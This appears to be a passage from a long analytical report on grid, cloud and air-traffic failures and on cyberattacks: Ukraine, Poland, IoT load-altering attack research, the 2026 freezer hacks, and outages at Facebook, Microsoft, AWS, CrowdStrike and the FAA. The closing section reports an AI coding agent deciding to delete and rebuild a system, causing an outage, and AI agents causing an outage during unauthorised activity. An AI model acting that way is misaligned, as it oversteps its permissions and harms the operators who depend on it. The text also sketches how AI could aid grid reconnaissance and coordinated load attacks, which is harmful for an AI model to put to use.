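A joint US and Canadian task force investigated the blackout of 14 August 2003, which began in Ohio. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a local utility, stopped working. It gave no sign that it had failed, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. A monitoring program at the regional coordinator, which might have caught the problem, was also ineffective for most of the afternoon.

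Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines tripped after sagging into trees that the company had failed to trim. None was carrying more than its rated load, and the first was carrying less than half. Their load moved to smaller lines, and more than a dozen of those then failed. People outside the control room phoned to report trouble, but the operators still did not grasp how weak their grid had become.

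At 4:06 another large line tripped. It had no short circuit, but its relay disconnected it because the combination of high current and low voltage resembled one. After that the cascade was too fast for anyone to stop. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down, and some 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario had lost power. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

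The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the 4:06 trip could have prevented the blackout. The cascade cut off about 61,800 MW, roughly 41 times as much. But operators who don't know they have lost three lines are unlikely to deliberately cut power to part of Cleveland.

The alarm software did not control any equipment, so by the standards that operators now apply to AI, it was a purely advisory tool. Such tools seem the safest to install, but the failure of this one removed the chance to stop the cascade early. The task force found no evidence of a malicious attack. An AI that summarises alarms for a control room could fail in the same way if it left out the important alarm.

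### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors within about half an hour. US officials who investigated in Ukraine reported that the hackers had used stolen logins to operate the companies' control systems remotely. The hackers opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for between one and six hours. They also erased computers and flooded a call centre with calls, so customers had trouble reporting the outage. Staff restored power by closing the breakers by hand at the substations, but some control rooms worked with damaged systems for months.

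The hackers opened each breaker themselves, and the rest of the Ukrainian grid stayed up, so this outage did not spread like the one in 2003. To black out ten times as many people, they would have needed to control far more substations, or to understand the grid well enough to start a failure that would spread on its own.

The attack of 17 December 2016 relied more on automation. Just before midnight, malware disconnected a transmission substation near Kyiv by sending commands in the protocols that grid equipment uses. The outage lasted a little over an hour and cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity demand at that time of night. The industrial security firm Dragos later argued that the attackers had also meant to disable protective relays, so that engineers would damage equipment when they restored power, but had made a mistake in the code.

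The attack with more automation caused the shorter outage. It still worries engineers, because once someone has written software that can operate substations, using it at another one takes less work. But people still had to prepare that software for the equipment at a particular site.

### The Polish attacks of December 2025

Russia-linked hackers attacked Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and severe cold. In its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, calls it the first cyberattack on the sector with a purely destructive aim.

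At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the local grids because attackers had damaged the equipment that carries readings and commands. The farms kept producing electricity. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the attackers also had enough access to threaten production, but the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped at once. Operators keep spare capacity for accidents, and it would have covered the lost production.

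The attackers also tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They had stolen information over a long period, but security software blocked the destructive program. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's findings don't support this for the grid as a whole. The minister may have been referring to the heat plant, where the danger was greater. *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (gov.pl, 2026) said there had been no blackout.

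A smaller heat and power plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to harm. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that a grid company ran for its equipment, to a controller at the plant that still had its factory password. The two sites' only connection was this network, which their owners trusted and which let any device contact any other.

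At about 7 a.m. the attackers stopped the plant's steam turbine and its water treatment system. Staff began restoring the controllers from backups around half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network. The plant was out of action only briefly, and no customers lost heat or electricity. Because maintenance was under way, managers first assumed a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack because of what had happened elsewhere that day. It took more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in.

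CERT Polska linked the main campaign to a group that analysts associate with Russia's security service, the FSB. The security firms ESET and Dragos had attributed it, with moderate confidence, to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). The FSB was also formally blamed in July 2026, according to The Record.

AI seems to have played a small part. On the same day, the attackers used a script to overwrite files at a manufacturing company, and CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote much of it. One function in the script contained nonsensical comments and damaged only part of each file, apparently to save time, but it was so badly written that it took longer than overwriting the whole file would have. The attack on the heat plant used automated scripts, and the findings contain no sign of an AI agent.

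However, an AI agent might have helped with the parts of the attack that failed. The attackers spent more than a week exploring the small plant's network but still couldn't connect to some of its motor drives. CERT Polska attributes this to incomplete reconnaissance. Today's agents are good at this kind of patient checking. An agent would probably produce more detectable activity than the human attackers did, but nobody at this plant noticed them.

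### Data centres that disconnected themselves

On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid, although there had been no attack and no order from the utility. The official account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces standards for the region's large grids.

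The disturbance began when a lightning arrestor, a part that protects a power line from voltage surges, failed. Relays disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it, as they were set to do because many faults clear by themselves. This fault did not clear, so the line had six brief faults in 82 seconds, and each made the voltage in the area dip for less than a tenth of a second.

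Data centres have batteries to carry them through such dips. But some also switch to backup power if they detect three dips within a minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load immediately disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours.

Losing demand has the opposite effect from losing a power station, so frequency and voltage rose. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports it. There was no blackout, and NERC gives no number of people affected. The grid that covers eastern North America is very large, and a disturbance of the same size would matter more on a small one.

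In this case every device did what its owner wanted. It made sense for the relays to try the line again and for each data centre to protect its computers. The trouble came from combining the two routines in an area with so many data centres. The home batteries that all charge in the same cheap hour are a similar case, but the data centres acted together without AI because their settings were similar.

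The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took out another line in northern Virginia, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. That raised the voltage, which caused a further 1,099 MW of demand to leave the grid. According to PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, total demand fell by nearly 4%, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, and more than twice the size of those in July 2024 and February 2025.

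This event began as a cascade does, with the first group's departure causing the second's, but it went no further. PJM reduced the output of power stations and brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes, where the standard allows 30. The grid had no serious reliability problems, although PJM and the local utility Dominion saw large swings in voltage and frequency.

Planners have traditionally prepared for a sudden loss of supply rather than of demand. NERC (2026) analysed numerous unexpected losses of computing load since 2022, in Texas as well as the east, and found that planning studies had not predicted them. Earlier voluntary advice had also achieved little. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) reports that most companies that replied lacked adequate procedures for dealing with customers with computing loads. In May 2026 NERC therefore issued a Level 3 alert, its highest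 level (Mitchell, *NERC to Host FAQ Webinar on Level 3 Computational Load Alert Requirements*).

A federal regulator has ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable rules by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the most relevant rule, on staying connected through brief disturbances, until 2027. Meanwhile, data centres are growing quickly, partly to run AI. If the largest simultaneous loss kept growing by a factor of 2.5 every two years, it would pass 9,000 MW in 2028. That growth rate is based on only two intervals, too few for a reliable forecast, and new settings could stop the growth. But a loss of that size would be much harder to manage.

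### Inverters with the same settings

Grid engineers have met this problem before with generators. PJM compares the data centres with wind and solar farms whose inverters disconnected during minor disturbances because of limits in their settings. PJM approved voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019.

Germany had a similar problem with rooftop solar. Its technical rules had required owners to set their inverters to switch off if frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was harmless when there were few panels, but once there were hundreds of thousands, a modest rise in frequency could have made them all switch off together, turning a small surplus of power into a dangerous shortage. From 2012 the government required owners to change the settings on more than 300,000 installations.

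Generators that disconnect one after another can bring down a whole grid, as they did in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, when voltage rose too high. Manufacturers can often update inverters over the internet, which adds another risk. A faulty update, an intruder, or an AI system with permission to send updates could give thousands of inverters the same bad setting in one afternoon. Randomly delaying each device's response by a few seconds or minutes would help, since the grid can cope with a large change far more easily if it is gradual.

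### The dispute over connected appliances

The best-known study of hijacked appliances is *BlackIoT*, which Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor published in 2018. They simulated a botnet that switched many high-power devices, such as air conditioners and water heaters, on or off at once. In some simulations the change in frequency made generators disconnect, and in others lines overloaded and set off a cascade of failures. The attacker does not need to break into a power company, because the devices belong to its customers.

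*Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) explains how hijacked devices can overload power lines far away from them. When the devices change demand, power stations automatically raise or lower their output to match, which changes the flows across the whole network. Operators could prevent this by choosing a pattern of generation in which no such attack would overload any line. The calculation is difficult, and the safest pattern will often cost more than the cheapest one.

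Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in 2019 with *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy*, which tested attacks of this kind on a detailed model of a large North American grid and included protections that the earlier work had treated more simply. In most cases, relays and automatic load shedding prevented a large blackout. Some customers lost power, and the grid sometimes split into separate parts, but it was very hard to bring the whole system down.

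The two sides mostly agree about the physics, but they differ over which protections a model has to include and partly over what counts as a successful attack. Huang and colleagues make the stronger case on total collapse, because real grids have these protections. But load shedding protects the grid by cutting off some customers' power. That might satisfy an attacker who only wants to cause disruption, especially if they could repeat it every evening for a week.

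Later studies have mostly examined how much the protections can withstand. Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, used public data to simulate the grid of Great Britain. They found that cascading effects began above a certain level of attack, and that large, fast-responding batteries could reduce or prevent them. How well the batteries worked depended partly on where they were in relation to the attack, so total national battery capacity is a poor measure of how well a particular region would be protected.

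Some of the systems that protect the grid by controlling frequency and shedding load rely on communications networks, as Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks*. A simulation that assumes those networks work perfectly may therefore be too optimistic. The group built an open-source simulator that models the grid and its communications together. It also covers attacks in which the devices adjust to the grid's frequency as it changes, which are more efficient than switching everything once. Many load-shedding relays measure frequency locally and need no network, so this weakness affects some grids more than others.

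The danger looks smaller at the scale of a neighbourhood. *Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure* (2025) simulated attacks on home energy equipment in standard test grids and found that even an attacker who controlled all the devices from one manufacturer did not push the grids into a problematic state. But these test grids are known to tolerate voltage changes well, and a local simulation can't show what would happen to frequency if thousands of neighbourhoods changed at once.

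*Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) examines an attacker who delays the commands that grid companies send to customers' equipment through smart meters, rather than forging them. Delaying one command is unlikely to do serious harm. A coordinated attacker would have to collect many delayed commands and wait for a moment when the grid was vulnerable. Large producers must also be reachable by voice, so the attacker would have to control that route as well.

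Software is good at waiting and coordinating, so better AI could make this kind of attack easier to manage. It would not change how much spare power the grid has or how quickly its batteries respond. All of this research also depends on simulations, most of which assume that the attacker already controls the devices.

### The freezer attacks of 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took control of many powerful appliances at once by hijacking refrigeration systems in supermarkets across France. *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that workers arrived on Monday to find that freezers had been warming their contents. Damage at individual shops ran to tens or even hundreds of thousands of euros. The Paris prosecutor's office counted about 700 victims, according to *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin,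 2026).

Another wave hit Sweden, Belgium, Ireland, Estonia and several other countries on 2 November, but it affected far fewer shops. TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* reports that the Swedish chain ICA had trouble at 23 shops, eight of which had to throw food away. All 23 had connected their refrigeration outside ICA's centrally managed network. One Athens butcher found a unit set to 150°C, and a technician needed two hours to regain control of it, but the meat was unharmed (Chan, Burrows and Hadjicostis, 2026, *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*).

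Nobody had confirmed who was responsible. US investigators were also looking into refrigerator failures at military shops in August, which may or may not be connected.

The attackers did not need much skill. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* explains that staff run most such systems from a web page with a password, and that many of these pages were on the open internet. France's cybersecurity agency blamed weak passwords and basic security failings. Many of the controllers came from the same Danish manufacturer, which said most of the French systems that failed were old models that no longer received updates. Rival supermarkets often buy from the same supplier, so a weakness in one product can affect them all.

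Belgium's cybersecurity centre worries that AI will help people exploit such weaknesses, but investigators have not said whether AI played any part in either wave. The new agent frameworks are good at searching the internet for neglected login pages, but ordinary scanning tools can do it too, so AI may not have been necessary.

The freezer attacks are evidence that someone can seize many connected appliances in several countries on the same night, which makes the starting point of *BlackIoT* more believable. They don't show that this would bring down a grid, since the reported damage was spoiled food and fires in some French units, with no reported effect on the electricity supply. The attackers and the shops both had three weeks to see how the public reacted to the first wave, yet a security firm still found nearly 5,000 of the manufacturer's systems online in the week before the second.

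### Cyberattacks compared with weather and equipment faults

Weather causes far more power cuts than hackers do. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that the average American customer went without electricity for about 11 hours in 2024, and attributed roughly 80% of that time to hurricanes. Across some 160 million customers, the total comes to about 1.8 billion customer-hours. The 2015 attack in Ukraine, one of the most successful cyberattacks ever made on a grid, caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of outages, less than a thousandth as many. That figure assumes all 225,000 customers waited the full six hours.

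Bad weather can also cause the simultaneous failures that the one-loss rule doesn't cover. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze power stations and the gas supply that fed them. Frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes, and if it had stayed there for nine, more generators could have disconnected. Operators prevented a total collapse by shedding up to 20,000 MW of load, but more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

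Equipment faults and human error are the other everyday causes. Trees, a software fault and poor information together caused the 2003 blackout, and a failed lightning arrestor started the Virginia disconnection in 2024. Deliberate physical attacks have done more damage than hacking. Since 2022, Russian missiles and drones have left far more Ukrainians without power, and for much longer, than the cyberattacks of 2015 and 2016 did.

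The official record may miss some cyberattacks. The attack on the small Polish plant would have been recorded as contractor error if CERT Polska had not known about the other attacks that day. Such mistakes could hide some minor attacks, but they are unlikely to hide one that cuts power to millions of people, because investigators would study the blackout for months.

Past outages are also a better guide to storms than to attackers, who learn from each other and can choose when to strike. An intruder with access to a grid company's maintenance schedule could wait for a day when two large lines are down for repair. The intruder would still have to overcome the relays, the power reserves and the engineers who can drive to a substation and close a breaker by hand.

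## How communications and cloud services fail

Communications networks and cloud services (computing that companies rent over the internet) can be harder to restart than a substation, even when almost all their equipment works. They often fail because computers can't find one another or can't confirm who is making a request, and engineers may need the same network to log in and fix the problem.

### Routing, names, logins and central control

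Routing determines the path that data takes across the internet, which consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Each network uses a set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver data to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. If a network withdraws its announcements, other networks no longer have a route to it, even if all its servers are still running.

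Similar failures can happen among routers inside a single company. In January 2023 Microsoft was changing the address of one router when a command made that router send messages to all the others in the company's worldwide network, according to ZDNET's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage?* The routers all began recalculating their routes and couldn't forward data properly until they finished. The command has different effects on different devices, and Microsoft had not fully tested it on that router. Most services were back within two hours, but full recovery took more than five because the disruption had also paused the software that removes faulty equipment and steers traffic.

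The domain name system (DNS) translates a name, such as a bank's web address, into the number that computers use to reach the site. If the bank's DNS record is missing, customers get an error even though the website is running. Computers keep DNS answers for a while to save time, so some customers may not notice a fault for several minutes, and others may still have trouble after the bank has fixed it.

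Authentication checks that a person or program is who it claims to be, and one login service often does this for hundreds of other services. When Google's login service failed for about 45 minutes in December 2020, people could not open Gmail. They could still watch YouTube if they logged out, because the video servers were still working.

Most large operators also manage their equipment centrally. An engineer writes one instruction, and software sends it to 10,000 routers. This prevents many typing errors and lets a company close a security hole in an afternoon. But a bad instruction reaches all 10,000 just as quickly, and if it cuts the routers off from the network, the engineer can't send them a correction.

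### Facebook's outage of October 2021

Facebook lost several of these systems at once on 4 October 2021. According to the company, engineers doing routine maintenance ran a command to check the spare capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone because a bug in a checking tool kept the tool from blocking it.

Facebook's DNS servers, which were in smaller sites around the world, still worked. Engineers had programmed them to withdraw their BGP announcements if they lost contact with the data centres, since a server that loses contact is probably faulty. This rule is sensible when one server fails, but with the backbone down, all of them withdrew their announcements together, and the rest of the internet could no longer look up Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

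The outage lasted more than six hours and affected services with about 3.5 billion users. Engineers couldn't connect remotely, and many of their internal tools needed DNS too. The company sent people to the data centres, where the locks and procedures that keep intruders out also slowed its own staff. After repairing the backbone, engineers restored services gradually because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all the traffic could have caused electrical problems and new crashes.

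Meanwhile, people and their phones kept trying to connect to Facebook. Cloudflare, which runs a widely used DNS service, said that DNS servers around the world were handling 30 times as many queries as usual, which could slow down unrelated websites.

### Failover and repeated attempts

Failover usually prevents outages, but it needs spare capacity. A gateway is a group of servers that users' connections pass through on their way to a service such as email. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers running at 75% load. If 14 go out of service, the other 86 must do the work of 75 fully loaded servers, so their load rises to 87% and the gateway still works. If traffic then grows by 15%, they must do the work of 86.25 servers, which is slightly more than they can handle. With all 100 servers running, the same growth would have raised the load to only 86%.

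The outcome depends on how the servers handle overload. If they turn away the surplus, about one request in 350 fails, and few people will notice. If an overloaded server crashes, failover moves its share to the remaining 85, which become more overloaded. By the time 20 have crashed, the other 66 face 131% of their capacity. A well-designed gateway refuses some requests to prevent this kind of cascade, and a grid operator sheds load for the same reason.

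Repeated attempts make an overload worse. If a gateway can handle 1,000 requests a second and 1,050 new ones arrive each second, 50 fail in the first second. If every failed request is retried a second later, 1,100 arrive in the next second and 1,150 in the one after. After a minute the gateway receives about 4,050 requests a second, four times its capacity, even though new requests exceed that capacity by only 5%. Software may keep retrying for hours after a person would have given up.

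Retries also slow recovery. If all 100 servers have crashed and engineers restart five of them, those five receive enough work for 75, which is 15 times what they can handle even without retries. They will probably crash again. Engineers therefore have to bring back many servers together or let users in gradually. Programmers can help by making software wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, and by adding a random delay so that a million phones don't all retry at the same moment.

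### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed in much this way on 12 November 2026. The company's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a latent defect in the Windows set-up of its gateway servers, which made servers unresponsive under heavier load. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* describes the problem as lock contention, in which many tasks queue for one shared resource. Extra processor cores can lengthen the queue because they let more tasks compete for the resource at once. Newer servers with more cores suffered more, and Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on older ones with fewer.

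The defective code began rolling out in July and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then three ordinary conditions coincided. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, an automated system moved the traffic for Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that Exchange Online used, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. About 15 hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak.

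The invented gateway ran out of capacity. Microsoft says that the three conditions together were within normal limits, and that its real gateway would have handled them without the defect. If so, its engineers had less spare capacity than their figures showed, and no way to know that in advance.

When servers stopped responding, traffic systems sent their users to other servers, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of servers were unresponsive, Microsoft's Charles Lamanna wrote in a post quoted in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*. El Cronista applies that figure only to North American servers. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure but did not, because of what Lamanna called "a separate issue".

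Microsoft has changed its explanation of the missing 14%. Lamanna first attributed it to an unrelated problem the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The arithmetic is the same either way, but a company can choose when to do maintenance, so under the final explanation Microsoft could have done more differently.

Exchange Online was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Engineers took about three hours to establish that the cause was a shortage of working servers rather than a surge in traffic. Waiting connections immediately overloaded any servers that came back. The usual remedy of returning to the previous version of the software was too slow because the defect was months old. Engineers had to write an update, then remove every server from service, restart it, apply the update, restart it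 again and return it to service. They did this in large blocks, sometimes more than half of a region's servers at once. Teams and several other services could switch to a different route and recovered sooner, but Exchange Online had no alternative route.

People reported problems in more than 70 countries. Some British hospitals cancelled operations or went back to paper records. The Anderson Economic Group estimated losses of about $7 billion, which must depend heavily on guesses about how much work people do without email.

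Retries also helped somewhat here, because other computers kept trying to deliver the waiting messages. Exchange Online extended the retry period from 24 hours to 48. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) says that no email was lost, but Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that some never reached their recipients. Both may be roughly right, since a sender can resend an email that bounces.

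The outage seems less exceptional than Windows Central's description of it as a perfect storm suggests, because a similar one occurred a year earlier. In October 2025, a faulty setting disabled part of the network that delivers content for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*, a software bug stopped a safeguard from catching the bad setting, traffic shifted unevenly to the remaining machines, and regions that had no faults themselves slowed down. Microsoft restored that service in phases to avoid overloading it, and the outage lasted eight hours. The company now plans to make its failure zones smaller and to change how it redistributes traffic.

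### Amazon's empty record and CrowdStrike's bad file

On 20 October 2025, nine days before Azure failed, Amazon Web Services (AWS) also failed. AWS has about 30% of the cloud market, according to ITPro. Amazon uses an automated program to keep the DNS records of its database service current, and runs several copies at once in case one stops. At the company's data centres in northern Virginia, one copy was running unusually slowly and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list even though it was back in use. This left the database with an empty DNS record, so nothing could find it, although the database itself still worked.

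Each copy had followed its rules, but their timing caused the damage. Staff restored the record in about two and a half hours, but full recovery took more than 14 hours because other Amazon systems kept their own data in that database. One of them tracks physical servers by regularly renewing a short lease on each. Many leases expired during the outage, and when the database returned, this system tried to renew them all. It fell so far behind that renewals timed out before they finished and had to start again. Engineers stopped the cycle by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system.

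The failure disrupted many services, including Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and Lloyds Bank. Amazon switched off the DNS programs worldwide until it could correct the flaw. The company had automated this work to make it more reliable, and people did it by hand in the meantime.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers and grounded flights. The update was a file of new rules for detecting attacks. The rules referred to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it crashed, and because it runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed too. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the file through, and the company sent it to everyone rather than to a small group first.

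About 8.5 million computers crashed. That is less than 1% of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers include airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. The computers all crashed from the same fault and did not infect or overload one another, which makes this a pure common-mode failure.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't help machines that had already crashed. Some recovered after repeated restarts. On most of the others, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding the key to an encrypted disk. A mistake that a central system spreads in minutes may therefore have to be fixed on each machine separately. If the repair took 15 minutes on each of the 8.5 million machines, the total would be about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for around a thousand people. CrowdStrike said that about 99%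 of its customers' Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update.

### The air traffic failure of 13 November 2026

The day after Microsoft's outage began, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for about four hours, the longest such stop since September 2001. The problem began around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic resumed at 8:15, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

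The latest official account is a preliminary one that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave to Congress on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, tried and failed to install a router at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and came back on 13 November. He didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and a flood of messages spread across the network over a backup copper line. A router that L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier also malfunctioned.

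The FAA counted about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. An ordinary modern web server could handle that flood, but the FAA's older equipment became unstable. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Controllers had trouble with both their main and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026). A backup line helps if a digger cuts the main one, but it offers much less protection against a flood of traffic that can reach both.

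Some radar and radio kept working throughout, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. As at Colonial Pipeline, managers stopped the service themselves because they could no longer trust the systems it relied on. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days, affecting 1.5 million passengers. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on the first day but does not attribute all of them to the stop.

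The companies and officials disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two makes of router. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told the Senate on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured its router and sent data round in a loop, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new router, says it worked as the installer had configured it. Cisco, which made the older routers that the messages overwhelmed, found in its own review that L3Harris had switched on a broadcasting feature in the wrong part of the network, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

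Each party has a reason to prefer its own account, but the accounts are closer than the argument suggests, because two devices can work well together in one arrangement and badly in another. The parties disagree mainly about who should have known about the problem. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's supervision of it.

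Finding the source took hours. According to Cisco's review, L3Harris was slow to detect the instability, which prolonged the disruption. The network had a similar failure in 2009, when the system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers did not work. This time, L3Harris disconnected the El Dorado and Amarillo sites, which stabilized the network. The FAA then turned off the broadcasting feature on about 60 similar routers and suspended further installations, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

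Officials had some reason to be confident, because L3Harris had already installed the same kind of router at least 68 times without trouble. But 68 successes in a row would not be very surprising even if 4% of installations went wrong. At that rate, the FAA's plan to convert more than 3,600 routers would lead to over 140 bad installations. The real rate may be far lower, and most bad installations would probably cause only local trouble. Microsoft's three quiet months were similarly misleading, because the conditions that mattered had not yet come up.

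Investigators reported no attack and no AI cause in either of the November failures. Bedford said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), and Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools. Some people had suspected an AI scheduling tool that the FAA had recently started using. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that the tool's maker denied any connection within hours. The company had an interest in denying it, but the later findings concern only routers, lines and the people who installed them. No one has found a link between these failures and the payment delays at JPMorgan Chase three days later, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft, FAA, and Chase outages highlight vulnerabilities in critical systems*.

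### Accidents, intruders and Salt Typhoon

CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) argues that if an ordinary glitch can ground flights across America and stall hospital email from Toronto to Tokyo, a deliberate attack could do far worse. The accidents support part of this, because a single command, file or DNS record had enormous reach and the barriers engineers had built to contain a failure did not hold. The owners did not always know where the danger was. Duffy told senators that his department had expected work at El Dorado to have little or no effect on national airspace, which is why L3Harris was doing it on a busy Friday afternoon.

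But the accidents are poor evidence of how easily an intruder could cause the same damage. The people who made these mistakes had legitimate access, and their employers' tools carried the mistakes out. An intruder would have to get that access first. To repeat Microsoft's outage, the intruder would also have to find a defect that Microsoft had missed in testing, then wait for the traffic that triggers it or create that traffic.

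Well-known accidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Network companies change their settings constantly, and almost all of the mistakes are small or quickly reversed. Only the few large, lasting ones make the news. An intruder who made one bad change at random would probably cause only a minor problem for a support team.

Facebook's outage took only one command and one broken check, with no rare combination of traffic and maintenance. An intruder with the same access, however, could pick the busiest hour, make several bad changes at once and damage the tools that engineers need for repairs, as the hackers in Ukraine did when they erased computers. Nobody deliberately obstructs the repair team after an accident. An attack could therefore well be worse than any of these outages, but we can't estimate from them how likely that is. The operators have also fixed or reduced the particular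 weaknesses that caused the outages.

In late 2024, American officials said that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese state, had broken into at least nine US telecommunications companies. The group obtained the call records of more than a million people, many of them in the Washington area, and listened to some calls by senior political figures. It also got into systems that telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025, the FBI said that the group had broken into at least 200 American companies and had reached organisations in about 80 countries. China denies involvement.

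That month, the United States and its allies jointly warned that the group had targeted large backbone routers and changed router settings to keep its access. This matters more for disruption than the stolen records do, because someone who can change a router's settings can probably also disable it. Yet no public report describes a loss of telephone or internet service caused by Salt Typhoon.

Salt Typhoon probably caused no disruption because it was spying. Spies on a telephone network need it to keep carrying calls, and an outage would lead engineers to the compromised routers. The lack of disruption is therefore not good evidence of whether the group could have caused any. Someone who controls a router can easily disable it, but networks can send traffic by other routes, and nobody outside the investigation knows whether the group controlled enough routers in one network at the same time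 to block those too. Officials worry more about disruption by Volt Typhoon, even though Salt Typhoon got further into telephone companies, because Volt Typhoon did not seem to be spying.

### AI agents and changes to networks

Telephone companies have been automating network changes for years. The industry association TM Forum grades networks from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where software does everything. Several large operators rate parts of their own networks at level 4, where software makes and carries out most decisions within a given area. Much of this software consists of fixed rules or small predictive models rather than agents built on language models.

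There is little public evidence about agents, and the closest case is again at Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, when engineers let it make changes and it decided to delete and rebuild part of a system. Amazon replied that the interruption had affected one cost-tracking tool in one region, and that an engineer's overly broad permissions had caused it, not the AI. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same, but few engineers would delete a working system to fix a small problem in it. The case involved a minor service and not a change to network routing.

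The outage that OpenAI's agents caused with their message board in July 2026 was closer to the overloads described above, but it was an accident during unauthorised activity rather than a failure of network management. No public report attributes a large telephone or internet outage to a change made by an AI agent. But companies write most of the reports on their own outages, and few would choose to draw attention to an AI agent's role.

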